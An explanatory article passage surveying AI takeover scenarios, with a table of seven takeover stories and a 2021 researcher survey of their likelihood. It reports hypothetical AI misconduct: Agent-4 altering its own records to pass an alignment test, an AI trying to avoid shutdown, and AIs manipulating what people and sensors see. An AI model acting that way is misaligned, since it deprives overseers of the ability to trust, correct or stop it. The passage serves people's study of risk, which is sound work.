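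True claims do not always prevail in the story. When Elara-3 and Agent-4 test each other's alignment, Agent-4 has already altered its own records, and human experts find the results ambiguous. The author thinks the misaligned AIs would eventually have taken over if Elara-3 had overtaken them later. Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped shape the scenario, finds its sequence of events a bit too fast and optimistic.

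These protections work much better against a revolt than against a gradual loss of control. Rivalry between AIs makes it harder for them to conspire, but it also pushes companies and armies to remove people from decisions. An AI that faithfully serves its owner can help that owner beat competitors and still leave humanity with less control.

### Seven takeover stories and a survey

Sam Clarke and Samuel Martin compared seven prominent stories of AI takeover. They found that three variables were enough to tell the stories apart: whether AI capabilities suddenly jump, whether one AI or many take over, and how the AIs' goals differ from what people want. Most of the stories involve many AIs.

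| Story | Sudden jump? | AIs that take over | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box, the classic takeover | Yes | One | A superintelligence overpowers everyone |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes | Several | AIs divide up the world and use up what humans need |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | No | Many | AIs pursue measurable targets, and people slowly lose influence |
| Another alignment failure story (Christiano) | No | Many | AIs make the world look good by controlling what people and sensors see |
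| Production web (Critch) | No | Many | AI companies maximise output at human expense |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | No | Many | AIs that seek influence break free, perhaps during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff with a DSA (Kokotajlo) | No | One | One AI gets far enough ahead to defeat the rest |

Clarke and Martin also cite *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), which reports answers from 75 of the 135 safety and governance researchers who received the survey in August 2020. The survey asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were the classic takeover, the two parts of "What failure looks like", war between humans and deliberate misuse. The median for each was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent.

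The median probability for the three AI takeover scenarios combined was 50 per cent, although their separate medians add up to 37.5 per cent at most. This can happen because researchers disagreed about which of the three was most likely. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more. On average, researchers gave 16 per cent to the classic takeover and 34 per cent to the two scenarios with many AIs combined.

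This comparison is somewhat biased against the classic takeover, because the survey counted the first part of "What failure looks like" as having happened if people permanently lost "some influence over the future", a much weaker condition than losing nearly everything of value. Respondents' median confidence in their answers was also only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Although 69 per cent had lowered their estimate for the classic takeover since entering the field, some may have done so only because they now expected another disaster to happen first.

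The survey also predates ChatGPT and today's AI agents. A larger survey by AI Impacts found that the median machine learning researcher put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at about 5 to 10 per cent, but that figure does not separate takeovers by one AI from takeovers by many. The AI Futures Project's story from 2026 does not fit neatly into any row of the table. It begins with a single AI trying to avoid shutdown, continues with an alliance of two, and ends with a treaty upheld by an enforcer that three AIs built.
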